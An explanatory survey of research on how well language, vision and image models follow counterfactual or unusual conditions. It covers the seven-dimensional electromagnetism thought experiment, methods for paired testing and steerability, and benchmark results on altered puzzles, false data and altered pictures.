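# How reliably pretrained generative models follow unusual or counterfactual conditions

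## What conditioning is and why an unlikely condition is hard to follow

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or video resembling the material it learned from. Users steer it with a condition, which here means anything the output depends on, such as a written prompt, a persona, a date, a picture or a target score. Most conditions are ordinary, and models handle them well. Models have more difficulty with conditions that are rare in the training data and with counterfactual conditions, which contradict the world as the data describes it. A model may follow such a condition, or it may produce roughly what it would have without the unusual part.

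*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long report on how to use language models safely, proposes an experiment on this problem. The experimenter changes the number of spatial dimensions in an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook to seven, then has a language model continue the text. The model might continue the textbook from its training data as if the number were unchanged, write science fiction, give correct physics for seven dimensions, or do something else. The report suggests using a subject in which the right counterfactual answer is known, and varying how much the altered page differs from the most similar text in the training data to see how the continuation changes.

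Electromagnetism is a useful example because its correct form in seven dimensions can be worked out. A point charge's field spreads over a surface around the charge. In three dimensions, the area of that surface grows with the square of the distance r, so the field weakens as 1/r². In n dimensions, the area grows as r^(n−1), and *On Maxwell electrodynamics in multi-dimensional spaces* (Frolov, 2022) derives a field of Q/r^(n−1) for a charge Q. Doubling the distance in seven dimensions therefore reduces the field to 1/64 of its strength, compared with 1/4 in three, so a single number in the continuation can show that the model has reverted to ordinary physics. Other parts of the textbook page are harder to convert. Textbooks write Maxwell's equations using an operation called the curl, but Frolov notes that it has no reliable and practical definition in four or more dimensions. The magnetic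 field also has 21 components in seven dimensions, rather than three. A model that corrected the exponent but kept the old curl equations would have followed the condition only partially.

Anyone who controls a model through its prompt needs to know whether the output follows the stated condition. Several safety proposals and tests also depend on the model following the condition, because they ask it to continue from situations that have never occurred. Some early work, such as Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), assumed a model that stays accurate under any condition.

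### Conditioning as a share of probability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which it processes text. Jermyn, in *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* (2022), writes this distribution as π(x), where x is a whole sequence, and the conditioned distribution as π(x|c(x)), where c(x) is some constraint on the sequence. The usual notation is

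P(x given c) = P(x and c) / P(c).

The formula takes the total probability that the model gives to documents satisfying c and computes the share that belongs to those that also contain x. The most familiar constraint is a prompt, which requires the document to begin with the prompt's tokens. For an image model, x is a picture and c may be its caption.

The prior is the probability a model gives to something before it takes the condition into account. The default is the output it produces when the user leaves out the unusual part of the condition, in this case the continuation of the page with "three" still in place. Reversion means producing the default when the condition asks for something else. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models on default and counterfactual versions of 11 tasks and found that they performed consistently and substantially worse on the counterfactual versions.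 The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the usual form of each task better than the general skill behind it.

The formula suggests that rare conditions cause trouble because, when c is improbable, P(x given c) is a ratio of two tiny numbers, and a small error in either one changes the result a great deal. Training does little to correct such errors because each context counts only as often as it appears, so a bad guess about seven-dimensional textbooks barely affects the training loss. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) describes the problem in terms of causal inference. It splits a question into its premise T, which is factual (T=0) or altered (T=1), and the rest of its content, Z. The training data supply answers Y drawn from P(Y given T=0, Z), and the model has to generalise to the altered case. The paper's example is "Suppose 6 is a prime number", followed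 by the question whether 6 is divisible by 2. The answer is normally yes, but the premise changes it to no by the definition of a prime.

This is somewhat overstated, since the training data of a large model also contain thought experiments, alternative histories and papers like Frolov's. But these are much rarer than factual material, and a premise seldom specifies everything else that has to change with it. For example, the premise that 6 is prime leaves it unclear what 2 × 3 equals.

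A strong prior can also interfere when the condition is clear and the method well known. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, on ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was a highly probable string of words and 47% when it was very improbable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones.

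What the model has learned to predict also depends on its training stage. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages. In pre-training, a base model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. In post-training, developers adjust it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, reinforcing the replies they prefer. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone writes the prompt as such a dialogue, because a helpful reply is then the most probable continuation. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines the Assistant character, and that the model still predicts what this character would say. Hubinger and colleagues were less certain that a model still counts as a predictor after training on human feedback.

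The difference matters in practice for the seven-dimensional page, because a base model receives only the page, while an assistant usually also receives a request. A request to continue the page "in seven dimensions" is strong evidence that the seven is deliberate.

### What a strange page is evidence of

Someone who types "seven" into the textbook page wants the model to suppose that space has seven dimensions, but the model conditions on the existence of a page containing that word. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional and explain it with a camera in a vault. We can condition on the camera showing a diamond but not on the diamond being there, since a picture placed in front of the lens would produce the same image. For a language model, the process that collects its training data plays the role of the camera, so every condition is a condition on what that process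 would record.

Hubinger and colleagues then describe what they call back inference, in which the model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the observation and predicts from those. The result depends on everything else the model has learned. If the observation is that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, whereas one that has learned he grew up there might infer an earthquake. Replying to a sceptical reader of the forum version, a co-author said that back inference is a way of thinking about what models do, and that they do not expect to find it literally implemented inside a model.

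Suppose the altered page could come from an ordinary textbook with a misprint, a piece of fiction, or a genuine treatise on higher-dimensional physics, with invented prior odds of 10:2:1. Suppose also that each kind of source is equally likely to produce exactly this page, so the page does not shift the odds. The probabilities are then 77% for the misprint, 15% for fiction and 8% for the treatise. If "seven" is a misprint, the next paragraph contains ordinary three-dimensional physics, so under these odds a model that ignores the change makes the best available prediction.

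More text can change which source is most probable. Suppose the prompt also states that the field of a point charge falls with the sixth power of the distance, and that such a sentence would appear in 1% of the misprinted textbooks, 10% of the fiction and 50% of the treatises (these figures are also invented). Multiplying each prior by the matching figure gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, or 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%, so the treatise is now the most probable source. The same arithmetic applies to sentences the model writes, because a language model conditions on its own output. If it writes "inverse-square law", the misprint becomes even more probable, and the model becomes less likely to follow the user's condition.

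People read in much the same way. Given "the mother gave the candle the daughter", listeners often understand that the daughter received the candle. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) propose that people weigh how well each possible message fits the words against how likely this speaker is to mean it. In one of the experiments they review, listeners repaired such sentences more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent, but the accent made no difference when the repair needed two edits instead of one. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* (2025) reports that readers also reinterpreted implausible sentences more often after seeing other sentences with errors. If models behave similarly, which these experiments cannot establish, then changing one word on an otherwise intact page is close to the worst way to set a counterfactual condition, because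 the result is only one edit away from a familiar text.

### Predictive accuracy and compliance

The misprint example separates two things people may mean by calling a model reliable. Predictive accuracy means giving the continuation that would most probably follow such a text in the world, while compliance means taking the stated premise as true and working out what follows from it. Under the invented odds, continuing the bare page with ordinary physics is accurate but does not comply at all. Correct seven-dimensional physics complies, although only 8% of such pages would continue that way. Science fiction may well be an accurate continuation, but it complies only to the extent that the story's physics really has seven dimensions. Hubinger and colleagues weakly suspected that GPT-3.5 treated articles with future dates as fiction, which may be an example of this kind of continuation.

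*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing software, prompts that contained subtly faulty code and an instruction to write correct code. Codex then wrote more bugs than it did after good code. This is reasonable as prediction, since a file that begins with bugs probably continues with bugs, but it does not follow the instruction. The paper argues that Codex was capable of better, because it wrote fewer bugs after high-quality code. The paper also considers confusion from the faulty prompts unlikely to be a large factor, because such mistakes are common in public code.

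Some reversions can't be justified this way. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) collects tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one task, the prompt asks the model to repeat each input exactly, shows several exact repetitions, and ends with a sentence containing the misspelling "prios". Larger models more often wrote "priors". McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a stronger prior for well-formed sentences. But a document made up of exact copies most probably continues with another exact copy, typo included, so the correction looks like a failure both to follow the instruction and to predict the likely continuation.

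*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) offers another way to tell an inference about what the writer meant from a lapse in comprehension. It asked models about implausible sentences, sometimes with a second task to perform at the same time. The second task lowered their accuracy and led them to misread as plausible some sentences that they had understood correctly without it. The evidence about what the sentence means was the same in both cases, so a better inference about the writer cannot explain the change.

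A post-trained assistant should comply when a user explicitly asks it to suppose something, but recent tests still find several of the outcomes on the 2023 list. Models that answer questions about video often ignore the change. *QuantiPhy* (2025) gave such models a video and one physical quantity from the scene, and asked for another. It then multiplied the given quantity by factors from 0.001 to 700, which should multiply the answer by the same factor. Most models' scores fell by 80% and the strongest model's by 70%, because the answers stayed near real-world magnitudes.

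Open refusal is one of the "something else" outcomes. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) scores answers to questions about altered physical laws from 0 to 3. An answer gets 3 for applying the new law correctly, 1 for falling back on real physics, and 0 for refusing, calling the premise impossible or giving an irrelevant answer. One could dispute scoring a refusal below a fallback on real physics, since a refusal at least shows the user that the model did not follow the condition.

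When a model follows a condition only partly, the failure is harder to notice than when it ignores the condition entirely. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of invented worlds and asked them to find the rules and predict new cases. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Claude and GPT found acceptable rules in all five of their trials, while Gemini did so in one and returned to the standard law in the other four. In a harder world, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. The models almost never predicted the wrong direction of change, but they often calculated its size from standard physics, and none of the 15 trials passed every stage. A reader who checked only the explanations would have concluded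 that the models had followed the condition.

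## How to test whether a model followed an unusual condition

In Zhang's invented worlds, the models' explanations often fitted the new rules while their numbers came from ordinary physics. To catch this, a tester has to know beforehand which answer would show that the model followed the condition and which would show that it did not. The standard method is a paired test, which poses the same task once with the usual premise and once with an altered one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* treats a task as a function from an input to an output under a "world", meaning the assumptions in force, such as counting in base 10. In these terms, a paired test changes the world while keeping the input the same.

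### The steps of a paired test

The point charge from the textbook page can serve as an example item.

1. Write down the default, here 1/4 of the field when the distance doubles. If the model gets this usual version wrong, its own wrong answer is the default.
2. Alter one element. Replace "three" with "seven" and leave the rest of the question as it was.
3. Fix the correct answer under the altered premise, here 1/64, before looking at any output. Drop items that the premise does not settle, such as what 2 × 3 equals if 6 is prime.
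4. Run both versions in separate conversations, so that the first answer cannot influence the second.
5. Score the answers for compliance, for the gap between the versions, and for the default share.

The prompt should also say that the change is deliberate, so that the model has no reason to treat it as a misprint.

Compliance is the percentage of altered items that the model answers as the altered premise requires. The gap is the model's accuracy on the usual items minus its accuracy on the altered ones. The default share is the fraction of its errors on altered items that match the default answer exactly. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 usual items correctly but 55 of 100 altered ones, and 36 of those 45 errors are the default answer. Its compliance is 55%, its gap is 35 points and its default share is 36/45, or 80%. The other nine errors might be slips in calculation, refusals or half-converted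 answers.

The share of wrong answers that match the default is informative only when a question has many possible wrong answers. On a yes/no question where the alteration flips the answer, every wrong answer is the default, so the share is 100% whatever caused the errors.

### Separating difficulty from the pull of memory

A gap of 35 points could also arise because the altered items are harder. *Reasoning or Reciting?* tried to match the difficulty of its two versions but acknowledges that this was not always possible. For example, addition in base 11 uses an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. A model asked for a note of a famous melody in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

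A third, fictitious version helps separate the two explanations. It should need the same steps as the altered version but concern something for which the model has no remembered answer. For the point charge, the question could describe an invented substance that spreads evenly over a boundary whose area grows with the sixth power of the distance. The answer is again 1/64, but the model has no familiar answer of 1/4 to repeat.

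Suppose the model answers 80 of the 100 fictitious items correctly. We can then attribute 10 points of the gap to difficulty (the drop from 90 to 80) and 25 points to memory (the further drop from 80 to 55). The default share of 80% supports this reading, because most of the errors match the answer that memory would supply.

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and paired each with 12 questions. They then made ten fictitious variants of each introduction by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Written rules kept events in order and related numbers consistent. For example, if an article counts fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers of injured and dead must add up to the invented total. The team also checked that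 the invented names did not exist, and toned down phrases such as "the greatest sprinter" that would point back to a real person.

An AI model drafted the material and 15 people reviewed it, spending about two hours on each document. They had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs, so letting a model write such a test unsupervised would be risky.

All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious documents when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. Yet only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on these questions repeated the answer from the real article. Familiar content seems to help models reason even when they do not copy a remembered answer.

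In the invented example, the fictitious items lack familiar content, so the 10 points assigned to difficulty also include the loss of whatever help that content gives. The low default share is little evidence of how the model handles altered premises. Contradicting what the model has learned should bring out the default, and a fully fictitious document doesn't contradict any of it.

Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details in their documents, so that real names appeared beside changed facts. Accuracy fell as the replaced proportion rose towards 50%, then partly recovered when everything was fictitious. This suggests that conflict with the model's memory lowers accuracy in addition to any effect of unfamiliarity, because unfamiliarity alone should have made the fully fictitious documents the hardest.

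Their results also show why the gap should be reported alongside accuracy and the ratio of error rates. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of only 1.4 points over all questions, but it answered just 77% of the fictitious ones correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 95.7% to 92.3%, but its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78. In the invented example, errors rise from 10 on the usual items to 45 on the altered ones, a ratio of 4.5.

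Numerical answers are easy to score, but for free text Tighidet and colleagues relied partly on an AI judge, and such judges make errors. The researchers compared 200 of the judge's verdicts with a person's and found no disagreement, but they calculated that its error rate could still be almost 2%.

### Checking whether the model understood

A model may fail an altered item because it cannot tell what the condition requires, or because it can tell and does something else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call these "can't" and "won't" failures and separate them with a recognition question. One prompt describes a point of view and instructs the model to choose between two answers according to it. The other gives the same description and answers but asks which answer expresses that view. The model has to be right for both of two opposing views, so it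 gets no credit for always favouring the same answer. In their experiments, which trained models towards one side of a disagreement, most models that failed to follow the other side on an item also failed to recognise it.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* used a simpler check, a much easier question whose answer also changes under the unusual condition. For arithmetic in base 9, it asked for the number that follows a given one. A model that answers 10 for the number after 8 is using base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary versions. When the task was to write code for an upside-down or rotated drawing, the check was to add a line at what would have been the top of the picture before it was turned. GPT-4 put the line in the right place but left some objects, including a house and a penguin, unturned.

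A model can recognise what a condition requires and still lose track of it partway through the work, without refusing to follow it. If the model answers the recognition question correctly, the tester can rule out that it didn't understand the condition, but still has to read the failed answers to choose among the other explanations.

### Checking that nothing else moved

A condition can also change more of a model's output than it should. Researchers who use language models to simulate people might describe one user as fond of risk and another as cautious, then compare their choices. The comparison only works if the description leaves unrelated preferences alone. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested this with questions unrelated to risk, such as whether the user would pick a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one.

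One study compared prompts that did not mention the user's colour preference, prompts that stated one, and prompts that said the user had none. For each type, it used total variation distance to measure how much the choice changed when only the user's attitude to risk changed. With two options, this distance is the difference in the probability of choosing either one. If the risk-loving user picks tangerine 70% of the time and the cautious user 50%, the distance is 0.20. A distance above 0.15 counted as a shift.

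The main test covered 477 invented scenarios and five models with publicly available weights. When the prompt gave the user a definite taste, the choice shifted in at most 3.6% of scenarios. When the prompt described the user as having no preference, it shifted in 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. If a user has no preference, the choice should not depend on their attitude to risk, though they need not pick each colour half the time.

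A model that ignored the persona would pass this test perfectly, so Ren and colleagues also checked that the risk description still changed decisions about risk. The description kept almost all of its effect under the neutral prompts. In one model, Qwen3-32B, adding a stated taste for muted colours kept the phone-case choices stable but reduced the description's effect on risk decisions by about 18%.

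The neutrality gap can distort an experiment's results. In another test, simulated investors chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt said that the investor had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk-lovers were 95.0 percentage points more likely than cautious investors to choose it. With the colours swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. These figures are averages across five models, two of which showed almost no colour effect or a slightly reversed one.

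A recognition question would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B reported the investor's neutrality correctly at least 97% of the time even though the brochure still swayed their choices considerably. Ren and colleagues also found no easy fix. They traced most of the drift to the point where the model reads the risk description while weighing the options. Blocking that step reduced the drift by 72% to 88%, but it also removed about 97% of the intended effect on risk decisions.

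When the altered physics changes the number of dimensions, the equivalent control is a question whose answer doesn't depend on that number, such as a multiplication problem. If the model's answer changes with the premise, the model is applying the condition where it is irrelevant.

### How many runs are enough

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a single run shows only one of the outputs a condition can produce. If a model reverts to its usual behavior in 5% of runs, ten runs will miss this about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). It takes 59 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

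Multiple-choice items need at least two runs with the options in different orders, even for a deterministic model, because the order can influence the answer. Dierking and colleagues averaged the probabilities over both orders. Ren and colleagues measured the shift within each order before averaging, which prevents opposite shifts from cancelling out.

Repeating one test item cannot make up for having few items, and related items provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. A model's answers to questions about the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so Tighidet and colleagues resampled whole documents when they calculated their margins of error.

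Even 100 pairs leave considerable uncertainty. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the default share runs from about 66% to 89%. If we treat the three versions as independent samples, memory accounts for 25 points of the gap, give or take 12 or 13, and difficulty accounts for 10 points, give or take 10. The data therefore show a clear effect of memory, but the effect of difficulty could be close to zero.

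### How far a prompt can move a model

Many conditions have no single correct answer. If a prompt asks for a more agreeable character, for instance, the tester wants to know how much more agreeable the model made the character. This is a test of steerability, which is how far instructions or examples in the prompt can move the output towards a target.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measure it with yes/no questions. They first ask a model whether it would say various statements that express a trait or its opposite, which gives its base profile, a distribution showing how strongly it leans towards the trait by default. They then put k statements of principle into the prompt, all for the trait or all against it, and ask again. The steerability index towards the trait is

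γ⁺ = [W(base, max⁺) − W(steered, max⁺)] / W(max⁺, max⁻).

max⁺ and max⁻ are the profiles of a model that gives every answer for or against the trait, respectively. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index against the trait uses max⁻ instead of max⁺ in the numerator. Both indices range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the model moved the wrong way.

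Suppose we simplify each profile to a single point between 0 and 1. A model starts at 0.7, rises to 0.9 with statements for the trait and falls to 0.3 with statements against it. The index towards the trait is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the index against it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The index towards the trait could never exceed 0.3, because the model starts only 0.3 below the maximum. A low index may therefore mean that the prompt had little effect despite room for change, or that the model started near the limit, and one needs the base profile to tell which.

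With one statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.22 towards the traits and 0.56 away from them, while IBM's Granite 7B moved only 0.05 and 0.16. More statements generally moved the six models further, though one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models sometimes moved back. All six models are now old, and Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no answers are only a rough guide to how a model writes at length.

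### Which outputs a prompt can reach

The average output can shift even when some outputs remain unreachable. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses control theory, the engineering study of how to steer a system towards a desired state, to study which outputs are reachable. It describes a conversation by its opening text, the prompts that follow, and a measurement of the output, such as its length or a formality score from 0 to 1. The reachable set contains every measured value that some sequence of prompts can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the values that prompts can produce from every opening. In practice, the paper relaxes this to at least 90% of openings (1 − α, with α = 0.1).

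Their algorithm estimates both sets by sampling:

1. Pick an opening at random.
2. Draw m prompts, or sequences of prompts, at random from a chosen collection, run the conversation with each, and measure the outputs.
3. Collect the measured values. For a continuous scale, include everything within a tolerance γ of each value. This is the estimated reachable set.
4. Repeat for k openings and keep only the values that appear in all k sets. This is the estimated controllable set.

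The guarantee for the reachable set extends the earlier sum about rare reversions. Divide the scale into N bins and ignore any bin that a random prompt hits with probability below p. The chance that m runs all miss a particular remaining bin is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance that they miss at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

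and at least N runs in any case. With δ and p both at 0.05, one bin requires the same 59 runs as before and 100 bins require 149. The result assumes nothing about how the model works. In a check with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, the formula asked for 104 runs where about 40 would have sufficed.

The number of openings, k, follows from similar reasoning. If fewer than 90% of openings can reach a value, the probability that k random openings can all reach it is below 0.9^k. The tester therefore needs k ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α), where α is 0.1 for the 90% threshold, ε is the largest share of the estimated set that may be there by mistake, and δ′ is the accepted risk of exceeding that share. With ε and δ′ both at 0.05, the tester needs 57 openings.

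The guarantee covers only the chosen prompt collection, openings and measurement. If a value is missing from the reachable set, prompts drawn at random from that collection rarely or never produce it, but a better-designed prompt from outside the collection still might.

Cheng and colleagues found that control was unreliable even on simple tasks. They asked three small language models for a story of a given formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. After five turns, none of the models could produce stories across the whole formality scale. When the first prompt also contained five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Success on one task did not predict success on another. For example, Gemma3-4B did not reach full control when asked just for an even or odd number. When asked for sentences with a long average word length, Qwen3-4B tended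 to revert to stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Larger Qwen models did better on formality, but without examples even the 14B version missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

Image models had similar trouble. The best of those tested, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 objects, although it drew more when asked for more. When the prompt named a corner of the picture, the models tended to put the object in the centre.

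A model can produce every value of an attribute without following requests for particular values. In the test of colour saturation, two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of levels, so they were controllable by the formal definition. But the correlation between the level in the prompt and the level in the image was below 0.1. A user who asked for 20% saturation could get almost any level. A tester therefore has to compare each output with its request as well as check which outputs occur.

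## Premises, puzzles and pictures that contradict what the model has learned

Since *Reasoning or Reciting?* tested GPT-4 in 2023, researchers have run similar tests on newer models, using puzzles, statements of fact and pictures. The models do worse on altered versions, but by very different amounts. Models asked to turn data into sentences scored only about 1% lower when the data was false, whereas models shown a picture of a five-legged dog almost never counted five legs.

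### Puzzles with one condition changed

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle starts with one newborn pair. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs in successive months is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made the rabbits permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without a reasoning phase answered correctly. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before its answer, went wrong in these steps:

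1. It read the condition that the rabbits are permanently infertile.
2. It set aside the literal meaning as trivial.
3. It took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile instead, as newborn pairs are in the original puzzle.
4. It applied the usual growth rule and arrived at the Fibonacci numbers.

This resembles the misprint inference from the textbook example. People who send a puzzle usually want it solved, so a wrong word may be more probable than a puzzle with nothing to solve. Jang and colleagues call this pattern input distrust. Even when the prompt explicitly ruled out the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving a stack of discs, the model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In other cases, models switched between several interpretations of the question or followed only part of the instructions.

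The full test contains 80 altered versions of ten classic puzzles and 84 altered competition mathematics problems. Some models can answer with their reasoning phase on or off, so the two modes can be compared directly. On the puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered 68% correctly with reasoning off and 37% with reasoning on. Yet according to an AI judge that read the start of each answer, it understood the changed condition in 96% of attempts with reasoning on, compared with 84% with reasoning off. Most of its errors with reasoning on therefore came after it had understood the condition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53% with reasoning on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%.

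The mathematical half of the test is less trustworthy, because some of its answer keys are wrong. One sample problem is to solve (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answers 3 gets no credit. Another key lists 1/36 as the smallest positive value of an expression that can go as low as 1/84. Errors like these could penalise careful reasoning in particular.

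Reasoning models outperformed other models in a different test. For *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles by hand, changing details so that the original answer no longer fits. In one of the original riddles, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. The variant takes place on a hot day in heavy rain, and not a single hair on the dog gets wet because the dog is bald.

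The eleven models solved nearly all of the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 got 60% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. With 149 items, the margin of error on each figure is about eight points, and probably more because the variants come from only 25 puzzles. The top three are therefore hard to rank, but o3 clearly did better than GPT-4o, solving 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missing only three that it solved.

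The two studies are compatible. Jang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within one model, whereas o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than whether they reason. A stronger model may follow altered conditions better overall, even if its reasoning leads it to abandon some of them.

Newer models do better on trick questions, though they still miss some that most people would find easy. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions whose obvious answer is wrong. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. GPT-4o, the weakest model in *Phantom Recall*'s ranking above, answered 40% correctly. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80%, each only about three points higher than without it. For 74% of the questions, Opus 4.6 was correct in every run.

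These questions have no usual versions to compare with, so they measure how often a model avoids a tempting answer but not how much its accuracy differs between usual and unusual versions. Tang also had no formal human baseline. Three of the questions never received a correct answer from any model, which could mean that they are very hard or that their answer keys are debatable. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 date from early 2026, and their successors may well score higher.

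### False statements in the input

A model that turns a database into prose has to reproduce the data accurately, whether or not they are true. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers made false versions by swapping in another real name, place or date of the same type. They also made fictional versions with invented names to control for unfamiliar content.

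Nine models with publicly available weights then wrote the data out as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The largest was Qwen3.5 122B and the smallest Qwen3 1.7B. An AI judge, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data.

Across the 912 facts that had all three versions, the average score was 4.49 for true data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for false data. The drop from true to false was 0.049 before rounding, equivalent to about one text in 80 falling from 5 to 1. More than half of that drop (0.030) also occurred with the fictional data, so a conflict with stored knowledge could explain only about 0.02. Language made far more difference, with the average for the three small models falling from 4.70 in English to 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

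Models did revert to real-world facts in individual cases. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Adding an instruction to treat all the data as authoritative and make no corrections changed the average score by only −0.012.

### How an AI judge can inflate the effect

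Kochelka and colleagues had a second AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, score the same texts. Its scores fell by 0.177 from true to false data, between three and four times as much as the first judge's. Since the texts were identical, the extra drop came from the change of judge.

To decide which judge to trust, the researchers scored 540 texts themselves, used them to refine the judge's instructions, and then scored 108 new texts. They measured each judge's agreement with their own scores using a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kimi's kappa was 0.71 on both sets. DeepSeek's fell from 0.56 on the first set to 0.35 on the new one. The researchers had refined the instructions using DeepSeek, so its score on the first set was probably too high.

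Even when a judge agrees well with human scores overall, its errors can still differ between true and false items. Kimi's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points on true data but by only 0.16 on false data. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the measured effect. One cannot just subtract it from the main result, because the human-scored sample contained an unusually large share of poor texts, but the true effect could be zero.

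A tester can look for this bias by having people score some items from both versions, then checking whether the gap between the judge's average score and theirs differs between versions. It also helps to test how the judge scores when told which version it is scoring. When Kochelka and colleagues told the judges, DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.148 and its agreement with people fell. Kimi's scores rose by 0.050, which was within the variation between repeated runs.

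AI judges also tend to be better at telling whether an answer is right than why it is wrong. In tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, one judge agreed with people on about 96% of final answers, but another, which classified reasoning errors, agreed with them only 71% of the time. Claims about how often a model "recalled" a solution therefore need more human checking than claims about its accuracy.

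### Pictures with an unusual number of parts

The largest effects come from vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text and answer in words. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, gave dogs a fifth leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, removed pieces from chessboards and added rows to game boards. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. (The image generators that helped to make the pictures had similar trouble: asked for an Audi with five rings, one often drew the usual four.)

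All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17% correct, and about 76% of their answers were the default. The 17% somewhat overstates their performance because it includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, about chance. Average accuracy on the other six kinds of picture was about 11%, and on animals with an extra leg it was 2%.

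Some of these tasks were difficult in themselves, such as counting the rows of a large game board or the parts of a small emblem on a car. People given limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so memory cannot explain the entire drop.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this difficulty. In each of its 554 pairs, two realistic pictures differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels, and most of the numbers are small. Twenty-five people viewed each picture for at most 25 seconds, and their majority answer was correct for 98.9% of the usual pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

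The sixteen models tested averaged 91.6% on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The default share was 77%. Each question had four options, so picking wrong answers at random would give a default share of only a third. The models included two commercial ones from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the usual pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, fewer than the much smaller Gemma 4 31B (64.6%). The models ran with reasoning switched off, so these figures may understate what Sonnet 5 and Luna can do.

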